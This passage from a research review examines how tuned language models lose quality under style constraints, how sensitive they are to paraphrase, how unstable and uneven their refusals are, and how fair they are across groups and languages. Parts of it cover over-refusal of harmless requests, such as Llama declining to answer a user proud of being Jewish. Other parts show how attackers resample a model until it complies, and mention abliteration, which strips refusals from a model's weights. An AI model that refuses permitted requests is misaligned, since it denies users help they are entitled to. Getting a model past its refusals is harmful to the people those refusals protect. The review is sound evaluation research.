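*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence of fragility. It tested models on 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons, first as written and then with one of eight bans added. The bans covered commas, colons, semicolons, bullet points, the word "the", linking words such as "however", and two combinations of these. GPT-4o, used as a judge, compared the normal and constrained answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic.

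All seven tuned models gave less thorough answers under the bans. The average loss ranged from 17% for Mistral 7B to 48% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.3 70B lost more (35%) than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (26%). In one case, a ban on commas cut Llama 3.1 8B's answer from 685 tokens to 297.

Among the base versions of three of these models, ratings fell by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral, and rose by 7% for Qwen. The judge preferred the unconstrained answer in 45% to 59% of pairs for the base models, compared with 78% to nearly 100% for the tuned models.

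However, the base models' scores had less room to fall. Without any ban, their answers scored about 6 out of 10, while those of the tuned versions scored between 8 and 9. Under the bans, the tuned Llama and Mistral models averaged 6.6 and 6.8, still slightly above their base versions' scores without a ban. Only the tuned Qwen model fell below its base version's unconstrained score, averaging 4.7 compared with 5.8. These comparisons are rough because the judge rated the answers in different pairs. A base model also has little training in following instructions, so it may ignore a ban on commas and keep the same score.

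Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, so the team asked ten people with scientific or technical training to rate 960 pairs. The raters weren't told which answer was which, but answers without commas are easy to spot. Their ratings for comprehensiveness fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, close to the LLM judge's ratings. Scores for information, such as correctness and helpfulness, fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as scores for verbosity and readability.

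In another check, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unconstrained answer and found only 49.8% of them in the constrained one. That figure overstates the loss caused by the constraints, because a second unconstrained answer to the same question would also leave out some of the first one's claims. The ban on bullet points provides better evidence of a loss, since answers under it kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims.

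#### The two-pass test

A model banned from using commas might write less because it can't write a full answer without them, or because the ban leads it to attempt a shorter one. To find out which, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had each model answer freely, then rewrite its answer under a ban. They used ten requests and two bans, one on commas and one on the word "the". The table shows the word count of the rewritten answers as a share of the originals.

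| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban included in the original request | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| Free answer, then a rewrite under the ban | 96% | 59% | 91% |

Llama and Mistral can write long answers within the constraint. Qwen recovered well from the ban on "the" (79%) but only partly from the ban on commas (40%), so it may also lack some of the skill. The team calls the loss a planning failure. However, the rewriting step told the model to stay comprehensive, which may account for part of the recovery.

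The team's second argument for a planning failure is less convincing. They trained a simple statistical model to predict an answer's length from the network's internal state before the network wrote anything, and the prediction worked best for the models that lost most under the bans. But a predictor that only detected the ban would show the same pattern, because the ban explains more of the variation in length when it shortens answers more.

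Commas matter little in practice, but developers often give assistants other style instructions. When Qwen 2.5 7B was told to skip openers such as "Certainly!", its answers shrank from 448 words to 113 and lost 40% of their comprehensiveness. Four realistic instructions, including a professional tone and plain language, reduced comprehensiveness by an average of 22.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 34.4% for Qwen. Some of this loss is expected, because the plain-language instruction restricts what an answer can contain.

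#### What a judge misses

The measured loss depends on whether the judge scores each answer alone or compares answers in pairs. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B showed a drop of 3.5% when answers were scored alone and 23.4% when they were compared in pairs. With bullet points banned, it showed no loss under separate scoring and a 12.9% loss in pairs. Separate scoring can miss the loss because a short answer can look complete and accurate until it is compared with a fuller one.

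Most of the LLM judges in earlier sections scored one answer at a time, so they could have missed such a loss. But judging answers in pairs may exaggerate the difference, because a judge may score a short answer lower for being next to a long one. The human raters also saw pairs, so their ratings can't show which method is closer to what a user would experience.

### Blocking a model's preferred words

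Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, interfered with models' word choices without changing the request. If the most likely next token would start a new word, their program deletes it and makes the model use the second most likely one. The model then finishes that word normally, and the program repeats the procedure at the next word. Stronger versions delete the top two, four or eight tokens.

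Their main measure is the share of correct answers that a model keeps:

R = (questions right both normally and with blocking) / (questions right normally).

The table puts the results for school mathematics, with one token deleted, beside the results of the bans.

| Model | Change in comprehensiveness under bans, base | Same, tuned | Correct mathematics answers kept under blocking, base | Same, tuned |
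|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7% | −48% | 8% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% | 14% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Olmo 2 7B | Not tested | Not tested | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Not tested | Not tested | 25% | 90% |

Tuning made Qwen 2.5 7B far more fragile in one test and far more robust in the other. Both results can be right because the tests disturb the model and score its answers differently. A tuned model is given a ban before it starts and may produce a different kind of answer, whereas blocking happens without warning, so the model has to recover word by word. One test counts a clumsy solution as correct if it reaches the right number, while the other deducts marks for every point an explanation omits.

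The advantage of tuned models isn't due to gentler treatment. Kamijo and colleagues measured the force of each intervention as

ΔS = log₂(P_preferred / P_forced),

where P_preferred is the probability of the deleted token and P_forced that of its replacement. If the model gave the first 80% and the second 10%, ΔS is 3 bits. If it gave them 95% and 2%, ΔS is about 5.6 bits. Tuned Qwen, Olmo and Gemma models are more certain of their next word than their base versions, so blocking pushed them further off course, and they still kept more correct answers.

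Some of the tuned models' advantage may come from being better at mathematics. R counts only questions that a model could already answer, but those questions may have been easier for a stronger model. Results for Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes fit this explanation. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, kept 6% of its correct answers both before and after tuning. At 32 billion parameters, the base model kept 59% and the tuned model kept 93%.

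Llama 3.1 8B gained almost nothing from tuning. It often fell into repetitive loops when blocked, and allowing it longer answers didn't help. Tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter version's accuracy under blocking from 36% of its normal accuracy to 75%, though this result comes from one run on 100 questions.

The benefit doesn't extend to every task. On trivia questions, tuning made little difference in any family, and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B kept fewer correct answers than its base version (45% compared with 53%). Nearly every programming answer failed because the keyword that defines a function has no synonym.

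### Ordinary paraphrases, before and after tuning

Neither test rewords a request the way users do. Ordinary rewording can still greatly affect a tuned model's performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B's chat version. Changes to exam questions usually have smaller effects. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had one model paraphrase about 600 school science questions for another to answer. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points for the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But some paraphrases slightly changed the meaning, which would lower accuracy even for a perfectly robust model.

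To find out whether tuning makes models more sensitive to wording, researchers need to compare models before and after tuning. The three studies below do so with different measures of sensitivity and reach different conclusions.

#### Variation between wordings

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. They collected 12 answers to each question, spread over several paraphrases, and split the variation in meaning into two parts. U_e is the variation between paraphrases and U_a is the variation among answers to the same wording. The sensitivity ratio is roughly

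ρ = U_e / (U_e + U_a).

With two paraphrases and six answers to each, ρ rose from 34.0% in the base model to 38.0% in the chat model on one question set, and from 25.5% to 32.1% on the other. A model that ignored wording would score about 16.7% by chance. With six paraphrases and two answers to each, the two models differed by only about one percentage point.

The ratio ρ can't establish that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, although Cox and colleagues conclude that it is. Suppose the base model has 34 units of variation between paraphrases and 66 within them. If tuning only made the model repeat itself more, cutting the variation within paraphrases to 55, ρ would rise from 34% to 38% without any change in how much wording matters. Preference training is known to narrow the range of a model's answers.

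Their calibration results are better evidence that a single wording hides some of the chat model's uncertainty. They measured how often a model's answers varied more on a question it got wrong than on one it got right. For the chat model, this figure rose from 79.2% to 83.6% on the first question set when they spread the 12 answers over six paraphrases instead of using only one. For the base model, it rose only from 87.5% to 88.1%.

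#### The weight on answers during training

Sensitivity may depend on what instruction tuning rewards. Developers normally train a model to predict the example answer and ignore the words of the request. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, instead minimised

L = −(λ_p · Σ log P(request tokens) + λ_r · Σ log P(answer tokens)) / N,

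where N is the number of tokens that carry any weight. Ordinary instruction tuning sets λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1. They tried 35 combinations of weights on five base models and three training sets, for 525 tuned models in all.

POSIX measures how much the probability of a model's answer to one wording of a request changes when the request is worded differently. The variants include spelling errors, new phrasing and changes of format. Ordinary tuning often left a model more sensitive than its base version, including for Llama 3 8B with all three training sets. Lower weights on the answer tokens consistently reduced sensitivity.

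The paper also points out that ordinary tuning gave the least sensitive model in only one of 15 combinations of model and training set. This is weak evidence against ordinary tuning, because with 35 settings, an average one would come first less than once in 15 tries. The comparison with base models matters more, but even there, tuning may raise POSIX by making a model more certain of its answers. A more certain model can show larger changes in probability without changing its answer.

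The answer weight can't be zero, because a model also has to learn how to answer. The best answer weight averaged between 0.55 and 0.64 on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, and 0.43 on a test of following instructions. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate weight as the best compromise between performance and robustness.

#### Training for one task

Further training on a single task can reduce sensitivity to wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always using the same instruction. He tested them with ten new wordings of that instruction and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ranking score across the ten, shown here on a 100-point scale.

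| Model | Before training | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.55 |

After tuning, sensitivity to wording fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller Qwen models. Much of the drop came from better scores on wordings that had worked badly before tuning. With the short training instruction, the smallest model's score on its worst wording rose from 20 to 48, while its score on its best wording rose only from 48 to 54. For Qwen 3 8B, the change in sensitivity was not statistically distinguishable from zero with either training instruction, although the difference between the two instructions was.

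The scoring method can also reverse the result. On a second task, matching products to searches, Choi found that Qwen 3 8B's sensitivity rose from 1.21 to 1.41 or 1.71 after training when the model wrote its answer freely. When he compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, sensitivity went from 1.36 to 1.19 or 1.38. The model used a permitted answer more than 99% of the time, so formatting errors don't explain the difference.

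All of Choi's models had already been instruction-tuned, so his results don't show how instruction tuning affected them. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) summarises previous research as showing that instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves sensitivity to prompts largely intact. That seems a fair reading of the mixed evidence on paraphrases.

Gains from training can depend on familiar wording. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) covers small models trained with reinforcement learning to do household tasks in a text-based simulator. With the original instructions, one trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.7 points higher than Qwen 3 14B, which had no such training. Most of the advantage from this kind of training disappeared when the instructions were paraphrased. General-purpose models without the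 training also did badly on the paraphrases, and those with 7 to 8 billion parameters lost 43% to 46% of their successes.

Robustness also includes resisting attempts to mislead. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 models before and after their final reinforcement-learning stage, using questions that both versions answer correctly without a misleading cue in the prompt. Cues had more influence after that stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, with increases of about 1 to 12 percentage points. The only test of a 70-billion-parameter model showed no change.

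### Refusals that change

Two models can refuse equally often but differ in how consistent they are. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested this with about 10,700 harmless prompts, made by rewriting 2,000 originals. Mistral 7B refused 499 of the 10,700 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500. By the paper's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severely "confused", compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

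To compute the measure, the team found the five accepted prompts most similar to each refused one. They then combined three differences in how the model processed the refused prompt and its neighbours:

confusion = 0.4 · (difference in token meaning) + 0.1 · (difference in token probabilities) + 0.5 · (difference in how predictable the text was).

A refusal counts as severely confused if its average score is at least 0.75. The models' overall averages were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen 3. Because the cut-off is just above Mistral's average and well above Qwen 3's, a modest difference in averages becomes a hundredfold difference in the headline figures.

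The score is also a questionable measure of inconsistency, because it rises when the model processes two prompts more differently, which could mean that the prompts themselves are less alike. The accepted neighbours need not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. Counting the groups of paraphrases in which the model accepted some prompts and refused others would measure F(r) more directly.

The grammar of a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. *Mood Matters* (2026) compares requests in different grammatical forms, such as commands and statements. Models refused the same forms most often whether the request was harmful or harmless, which suggests that the form itself affects the decision.

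#### The same request, asked again

Whether a model refuses a prompt can change even when the wording stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four tuned models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and the seed fixes the random choices. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed at least once on 32% of the prompts when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and on 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was. The table uses the Claude judge.

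| Model | Prompts with a changed decision, all settings | Same, temperature 0 only | Same, temperature 1 only | Responses that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

Gemma 3 12B made the most consistent decisions and refused least often, while Qwen 3 8B changed its decision on the most prompts and refused most often. A model that decides consistently is therefore not necessarily strict about what it refuses.

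Many of the changes involve partial help, which makes them less alarming than a switch from refusal to full compliance. If partial help counts as refusal, the average share of prompts whose decision changes falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. If it counts as compliance, the share falls to 17.8%. Copyright requests also account for much of the instability. About 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were.

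Some label changes come from the judge. For 154 of the prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses at temperature 0, but the Claude judge still gave mixed labels to the responses for nine of those prompts.

Unstable refusals also make a model easier to attack, because a user can keep asking. If a model complies with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and 20 attempts, that is 64%. Larsen found at least one full compliance in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, or 13%. He estimated that in half of those, an attacker would need no more than about two attempts.

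A model can score well on one kind of robustness and poorly on another. Mistral 7B lost the least under the bans on commas and words, and Qwen 2.5 7B lost the most, but Mistral did worse on the confusion measure, at 41% compared with 2.5% for Qwen. Yet Qwen changed its decision on about a quarter of Larsen's harmful prompts and, as described earlier, complied with a third of the requests in a common harm test. These results compare different models, and neither Larsen nor Anonto's team tested base versions, so they don't show how tuning affected refusal stability.

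### An experiment that would isolate safety tuning

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes closer to isolating safety tuning than the studies above, because it changes only the answers in the safety-tuning data. In some versions, the answers leave out the statement of refusal to reduce false refusals. Accuracy on ordinary tasks showed no consistent change, and safety on jailbreak tests remained comparable. However, the tests did not measure how much either changes when a request is reworded. No published experiment seems to measure sensitivity to wording with and without safety examples while keeping the rest of the training the same.

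*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that comparing Olmo's released checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of a training objective, let alone that of the safety examples.

A better experiment would include the control that the accuracy studies lacked. Researchers would train two versions of the same base model, one on a full public training set and the other on the same set with harmless requests in place of the safety examples. The replacements should match the originals in number and answer length, because a model trained on many short refusals might learn to write short answers to everything.

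They would also need to train each version several times with different random seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained with the same recipe can have different weaknesses, so a difference between a single pair of models could be due to chance. That project trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 866,000 instruction examples and 378,000 preference pairs. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment that retrained a small Llama model on Olmo's data to follow changes within each stage. Experiments of this size are feasible without a leading lab's budget.

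Every version would then answer the same ordinary, suspicious-looking and harmful requests in several wordings, with each wording repeated, plus a separate set of jailbreaks. Results should be broken down by type of rewording, because *Say It Another Way* (2025) shows that an average can hide large effects in opposite directions. The test instructions need several wordings too. In *Represented but misread*, base and tuned models judged who wrote a text, and rewording the question shifted the measured effect of tuning by an average of 0.30, when the effect itself averaged only 0.43.

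For each score m, which could be a, r or h, the quantity of interest is

E(m) = [F_reworded(m) − F_repeated(m)] in the safety-tuned version − the same difference in the control.

If both versions gave equally thin answers when told not to use commas, the safety examples would not be the cause. If E(r) were positive and E(a) near zero, safety tuning would be making refusals erratic without affecting ordinary answers. The researchers would also have to report accuracy and harmful answers, as with any flip rate.

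The experiment would need many requests to detect a small effect. With 1,000 requests for each version, a rise in the flip rate from 4% to 6% is only about twice the standard error, even before allowing for repeated wordings and differences between seeds.

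## Does safety tuning treat different groups of people equally?

Safety-tuned models do not treat all groups equally. The groups that lose out differ from model to model, however, and few experiments show that safety tuning is the cause. Researchers use "fairness" for three separate questions:

- Stereotypes: does the model assume things about people because of the group they belong to?
- Protection: does the model refuse to write abuse about every group, or only about some? In the earlier notation, this is the gap G(h).
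- Cost: does safety tuning reduce the model's usefulness more for some users than for others? This is a change in the gap G(a).

A model that refused every message containing the word "Jewish" would never answer one with antisemitic abuse, but it would also refuse to help someone who asked for Jewish recipes for Passover. It would get a perfect score for protection despite a very high rate of unnecessary refusals.

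### The BBQ test

The standard stereotype test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021). It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions, generated from 325 hand-written templates that each target a stereotype documented to cause harm. The questions cover nine attributes, including age, religion and disability.

Half of the questions are ambiguous. In one, the only context is that a girl and a boy stayed behind after the first day of middle-school math to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at math. The options are the girl, the boy and "unknown", which is the right answer. The unambiguous version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was scared of failing, which makes "the girl" correct. Other versions swap the two children or ask who is good at math.

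As *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) points out, a model that always chose "unknown" would look unbiased on the ambiguous questions. The unambiguous ones expose it. Here are three invented models, assuming that the evidence supports the stereotype in half of the unambiguous questions:

| Invented model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
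| Always answers "unknown" | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the stereotyped answer | 0% | 50% |
| Follows the evidence | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors follow stereotypes, so BBQ also has a bias score for each kind of question. The score runs from −100 to 100, and values near zero mean little bias (*Beyond Bias Scores*, 2025).

The models that Parrish and colleagues tested on the BBQ benchmark in 2021 usually guessed when a question was ambiguous, often in line with stereotypes. On unambiguous questions, they were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer matched the stereotype than when it contradicted it. Li and colleagues found a 150% rise in stereotype agreement in 2024, but BBQ is a better test than the one they used because a model can't look biased on BBQ just by saying "yes" too often.

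### Tuning on gender changes other biases

Training a model to be fairer on one attribute can change its answers about others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with DPO on 3,847 of BBQ's gender questions. They made two preference pairs from each question, with the correct answer preferred to a different wrong answer in each. "Unknown" was the preferred answer when the question was ambiguous and a rejected answer when it was not.

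They then tested the models on held-out gender questions and on the other attributes. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, so tuning on gender clearly improved fairness scores for other attributes too. Ambiguous questions about physical appearance were the main exception.

| Model | Average gain in accuracy, all attributes | Appearance, ambiguous questions | Appearance, unambiguous questions |
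|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 points | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6 points | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.7 points | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 points on those about disability. The paper lists a 2.1-point drop for Qwen on sexual orientation, but this looks like a copying error, because its overall figures imply a drop of about 0.2 points.

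Paraschou and colleagues call these losses "bias spillover" and conclude that improving fairness on one attribute can reduce it on others. A simpler explanation for the appearance results is that the models became more likely to name a person, since accuracy fell on questions where "unknown" was right and rose by more on questions where it was wrong. The same kind of shift in threshold makes a model refuse more or fewer requests of every kind.

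The study also measured only accuracy, not BBQ's bias scores. Guessing that the thin student is less intelligent lowers accuracy as much as guessing that the obese student is, but only the second guess follows the stereotype. The results therefore show that the models guessed more often on questions about appearance, but not whether they became more prejudiced.

The gains may also come partly from learning the question format, which the training and test questions share. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from learning about fairness. The training contained no harmful requests to refuse, so it is fairness tuning rather than safety tuning in the usual sense.

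### Stereotypes in tests that don't look like tests

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Redirected, Not Removed* that developers have removed stereotypes only from the situations that bias tests cover. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security tools. They tested seven models for nine kinds of bias, using about 45,000 prompts across seven tasks. In two "explicit" tasks, the model chooses which of two people should get a role or resource, or which of two sentences about different groups is more plausible. In four "implicit" tasks, the model fills in a blank, continues a story, completes a sentence or assigns people to jobs. The seventh task, long-form writing, falls in between.

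Their measure is

S = (stereotyped choices) / (prompts answered),

and they treat 0.5 as neutral. The table shows four of the tasks and the averages for all explicit and all implicit tasks.

| Model | Choose a person (explicit) | Choose a sentence (explicit) | Fill in a blank (implicit) | Continue a story (implicit) | Explicit average | Implicit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
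| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The paper's main claim is that models counter stereotypes in explicit tasks and reproduce them in implicit ones. Its own averages contradict this for four of the seven models, which made more stereotyped choices in the explicit tasks. These four include GPT-5.4 mini, which the paper presents as the strongest example of its claim. The scores do depend heavily on the task. Haiku 4.5 appears strongly prejudiced in some formats and strongly counter-stereotyped in others, among both the explicit and the implicit tasks.

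Some of this variation comes from how the team built the tasks. A score of 0.5 is neutral only when there are two options. The story task has three, so a model choosing at random would score 0.33. In the sentence task, the sentence about the marginalised group always comes first, so a model that tends to pick the second sentence would look unbiased. The job task tells the model to follow "common societal perceptions", which is close to requesting the stereotype.

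In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused more often when the description was negative. This narrower finding is more convincing because it compares prompts within one task.

| Kind of bias | Refused, negative description | Refused, positive description |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Political party | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Caste | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Religion | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Gender | 3.7% | 0.3% |
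| Social class | 1.3% | 0.5% |

When the models did answer, they nearly always gave the stereotyped answer. A model might refuse to say which caste is "polluted" but match "pure" with Brahmins, the caste at the top of the traditional hierarchy. That match implies much the same ranking as the answer the model refused to give. Still, the models answered most of the negative prompts too, so refusals hid only a small part of the stereotyping.

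Kumar and colleagues also suggest that developers work hardest on the biases that have the most benchmarks. They count seven published benchmarks for race, which has an average score of 0.61, and one for caste, which scores 0.73. But geographic bias and gender bias both score 0.65, even though geographic bias has one benchmark and gender has eight.

None of these comparisons tests a model before and after safety tuning. The team contrasts Grok, which rarely refused and made stereotyped choices in most tasks, with models it considers better aligned, but those models differ from Grok in much more than their safety tuning. A 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, which Paraschou and colleagues summarise, comes closer by comparing aligned and unaligned versions of Llama 3 70B. It found that the aligned version often overlooked race when the text was ambiguous. Sun's team thinks this kept the model's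 safeguards from engaging, so that it gave biased answers it might otherwise have avoided.

### Protection from abuse

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tests whether models protect some groups better than others. Khorramrouz and Levy turned prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, into 800 abusive requests with a blank for the target. They filled each blank with 41 groups in turn and gave the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced all three models, but the design is good because only the name of the group changes between versions of each request.

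| Attribute | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |

One model refused to write stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, where its differences were not statistically significant.

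Khorramrouz and Levy describe the pattern as stronger protection for historically marginalised groups. This fits most groups in the table but not women, who got about as little protection as men. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that protection is uneven because safety datasets concentrate on the groups most prominent in public debate. They could not check this, because models' answers don't show what was in the training data.

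Their own study of open-weight models used the hateful statements in ToxiGen to measure harmful compliance for 13 groups. The highest rate was Airavata's 8.99% on prompts about mental disability. Its rates for the other 12 groups ranged from 2.58% to 5.66%.

Al Hasan and Biswas's data don't support their conclusion that models in general protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. Airavata is the only model whose rate clearly peaks on either physical or mental disability. DeepSeek-R1 7B had its lowest rate, 0.05%, on mental disability and its highest, 0.59%, on prompts about Jewish people. Llama 3.1 8B had its highest rate, 0.20%, on prompts about women. Most of these gaps are also too small to trust, because the study's two judges differed tenfold on Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate.

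### Refusing harmless messages about a group

Strong protection for a group can also make a model refuse more harmless prompts about that group. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts that mention Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mention Latinos, compared with 8.61% of all its harmless prompts. When a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, the older Llama 3 8B declined to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

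Those percentages cover only harmless prompts. Comparing *all* refusals across groups is harder, because a group that appears in more hateful prompts will draw more refusals even from a model that treats every group alike. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's refusal rate as if its prompts had the same mix as the whole benchmark. Let t be the share of toxic prompts in the benchmark and t_g the share for group g. If the model refuses a share R₁ of the group's toxic prompts and R₀ of its harmless ones, then

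observed rate = t_g · R₁ + (1 − t_g) · R₀

adjusted rate = t · R₁ + (1 − t) · R₀.

Suppose that 60% of the prompts about one group are toxic, compared with 50% of the benchmark, and that a model refuses 30% of the toxic prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. The observed refusal rate is 22% and the adjusted rate is 20%. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

Δ = (t_g − t) · (R₁ − R₀),

which is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points here.

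Δ measures how far a group's mix of toxic and harmless prompts distorted its raw rate. For any model that refuses toxic prompts more often than harmless ones, Δ is positive whenever the group has more than its share of toxic prompts, so the paper is mistaken to label a positive Δ "over-protection" of the group. Comparing the adjusted rates, or R₀ and R₁ themselves, shows whether a model is more sensitive to one group than another. The distortion is small, at most 1.16 points for Llama 3 8B.

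#### Why bias tests can miss refusals

Many bias tests discard refusals before scoring, so they can't detect whether a model refuses more often for some groups than others. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open-weight models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a given mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 times for North Koreans and 20 of 60 times for Americans. In a second set of prompts, about what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 times for North Koreans and 33 of 60 times for Americans. Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B never refused.

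Keeping the refusals and scoring them as unbiased distorts the comparison even more. If a share b of the model's answers is biased and it refuses a share ρ of prompts, the measured bias is (1 − ρ) · b. With Llama's first set of refusal rates, that is 0.28b for North Koreans and 0.67b for Americans. Even if its answers about the two groups were equally biased, Llama would appear less than half as biased against North Koreans as against Americans, because it refused more of the prompts about North Koreans.

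Kashif and colleagues found this effect in practice. They ran seven scoring tools with and without the refusals. With six of them, including refusals lowered the measured gap between the nationalities or left it about the same. The gap grew only with a dictionary of hateful words, which contains "can" and so matched every "I can't". The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately from the bias of the answers.

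Uneven refusals also occur in models that process images. *VISTA* (2026) found that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the person in the picture was Asian and 35.4% when the person was Black. Four of the six models tested refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

Newer models don't always refuse fewer harmless prompts. On BOLD's harmless prompts, many of which concern race, gender or religion, the refusal rate fell from 8.87% for Llama 2 7B to 2.80% for Llama 3 8B and 0.53% for Llama 3.1 8B. But on ToxiGen's harmless prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61%, compared with 6.62% for Llama 2 7B.

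### The cost of safety in other languages

Safety tuning may also have worse side effects for users who write in some languages than in others. Low scores in one language, such as the Turkish results from Çetin's team, aren't enough to show this, because the model may have been weak in that language before the tuning.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, dealt with this by comparing each model with a copy of itself that rarely refuses. They used public copies made by "abliteration", which estimates a direction in the network's internal activity associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. Both versions answered the same 300 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in each language, taken from XSTest and OR-Bench. GPT-5 mini then judged which answer was more helpful. For a language L, the measure is

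C_L = how often the judge prefers the copy without refusals,

and the extra cost compared with English is C_L − C_English. A model's weak Thai should affect both versions, so it should largely cancel out.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai | Gap | Gap for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
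| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B, no reasoning | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

The largest gaps between languages were for Gemma on the hard subset of OR-Bench, where the penalty was 24.0% in English, 54.0% in Vietnamese and 54.7% in Ukrainian, one of two extra languages in the study. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the penalty is consistently larger for users of other languages than for English speakers. Their averages show this for only two of the four models. The penalty was about equal across languages for Llama and largest in English for Qwen 3.

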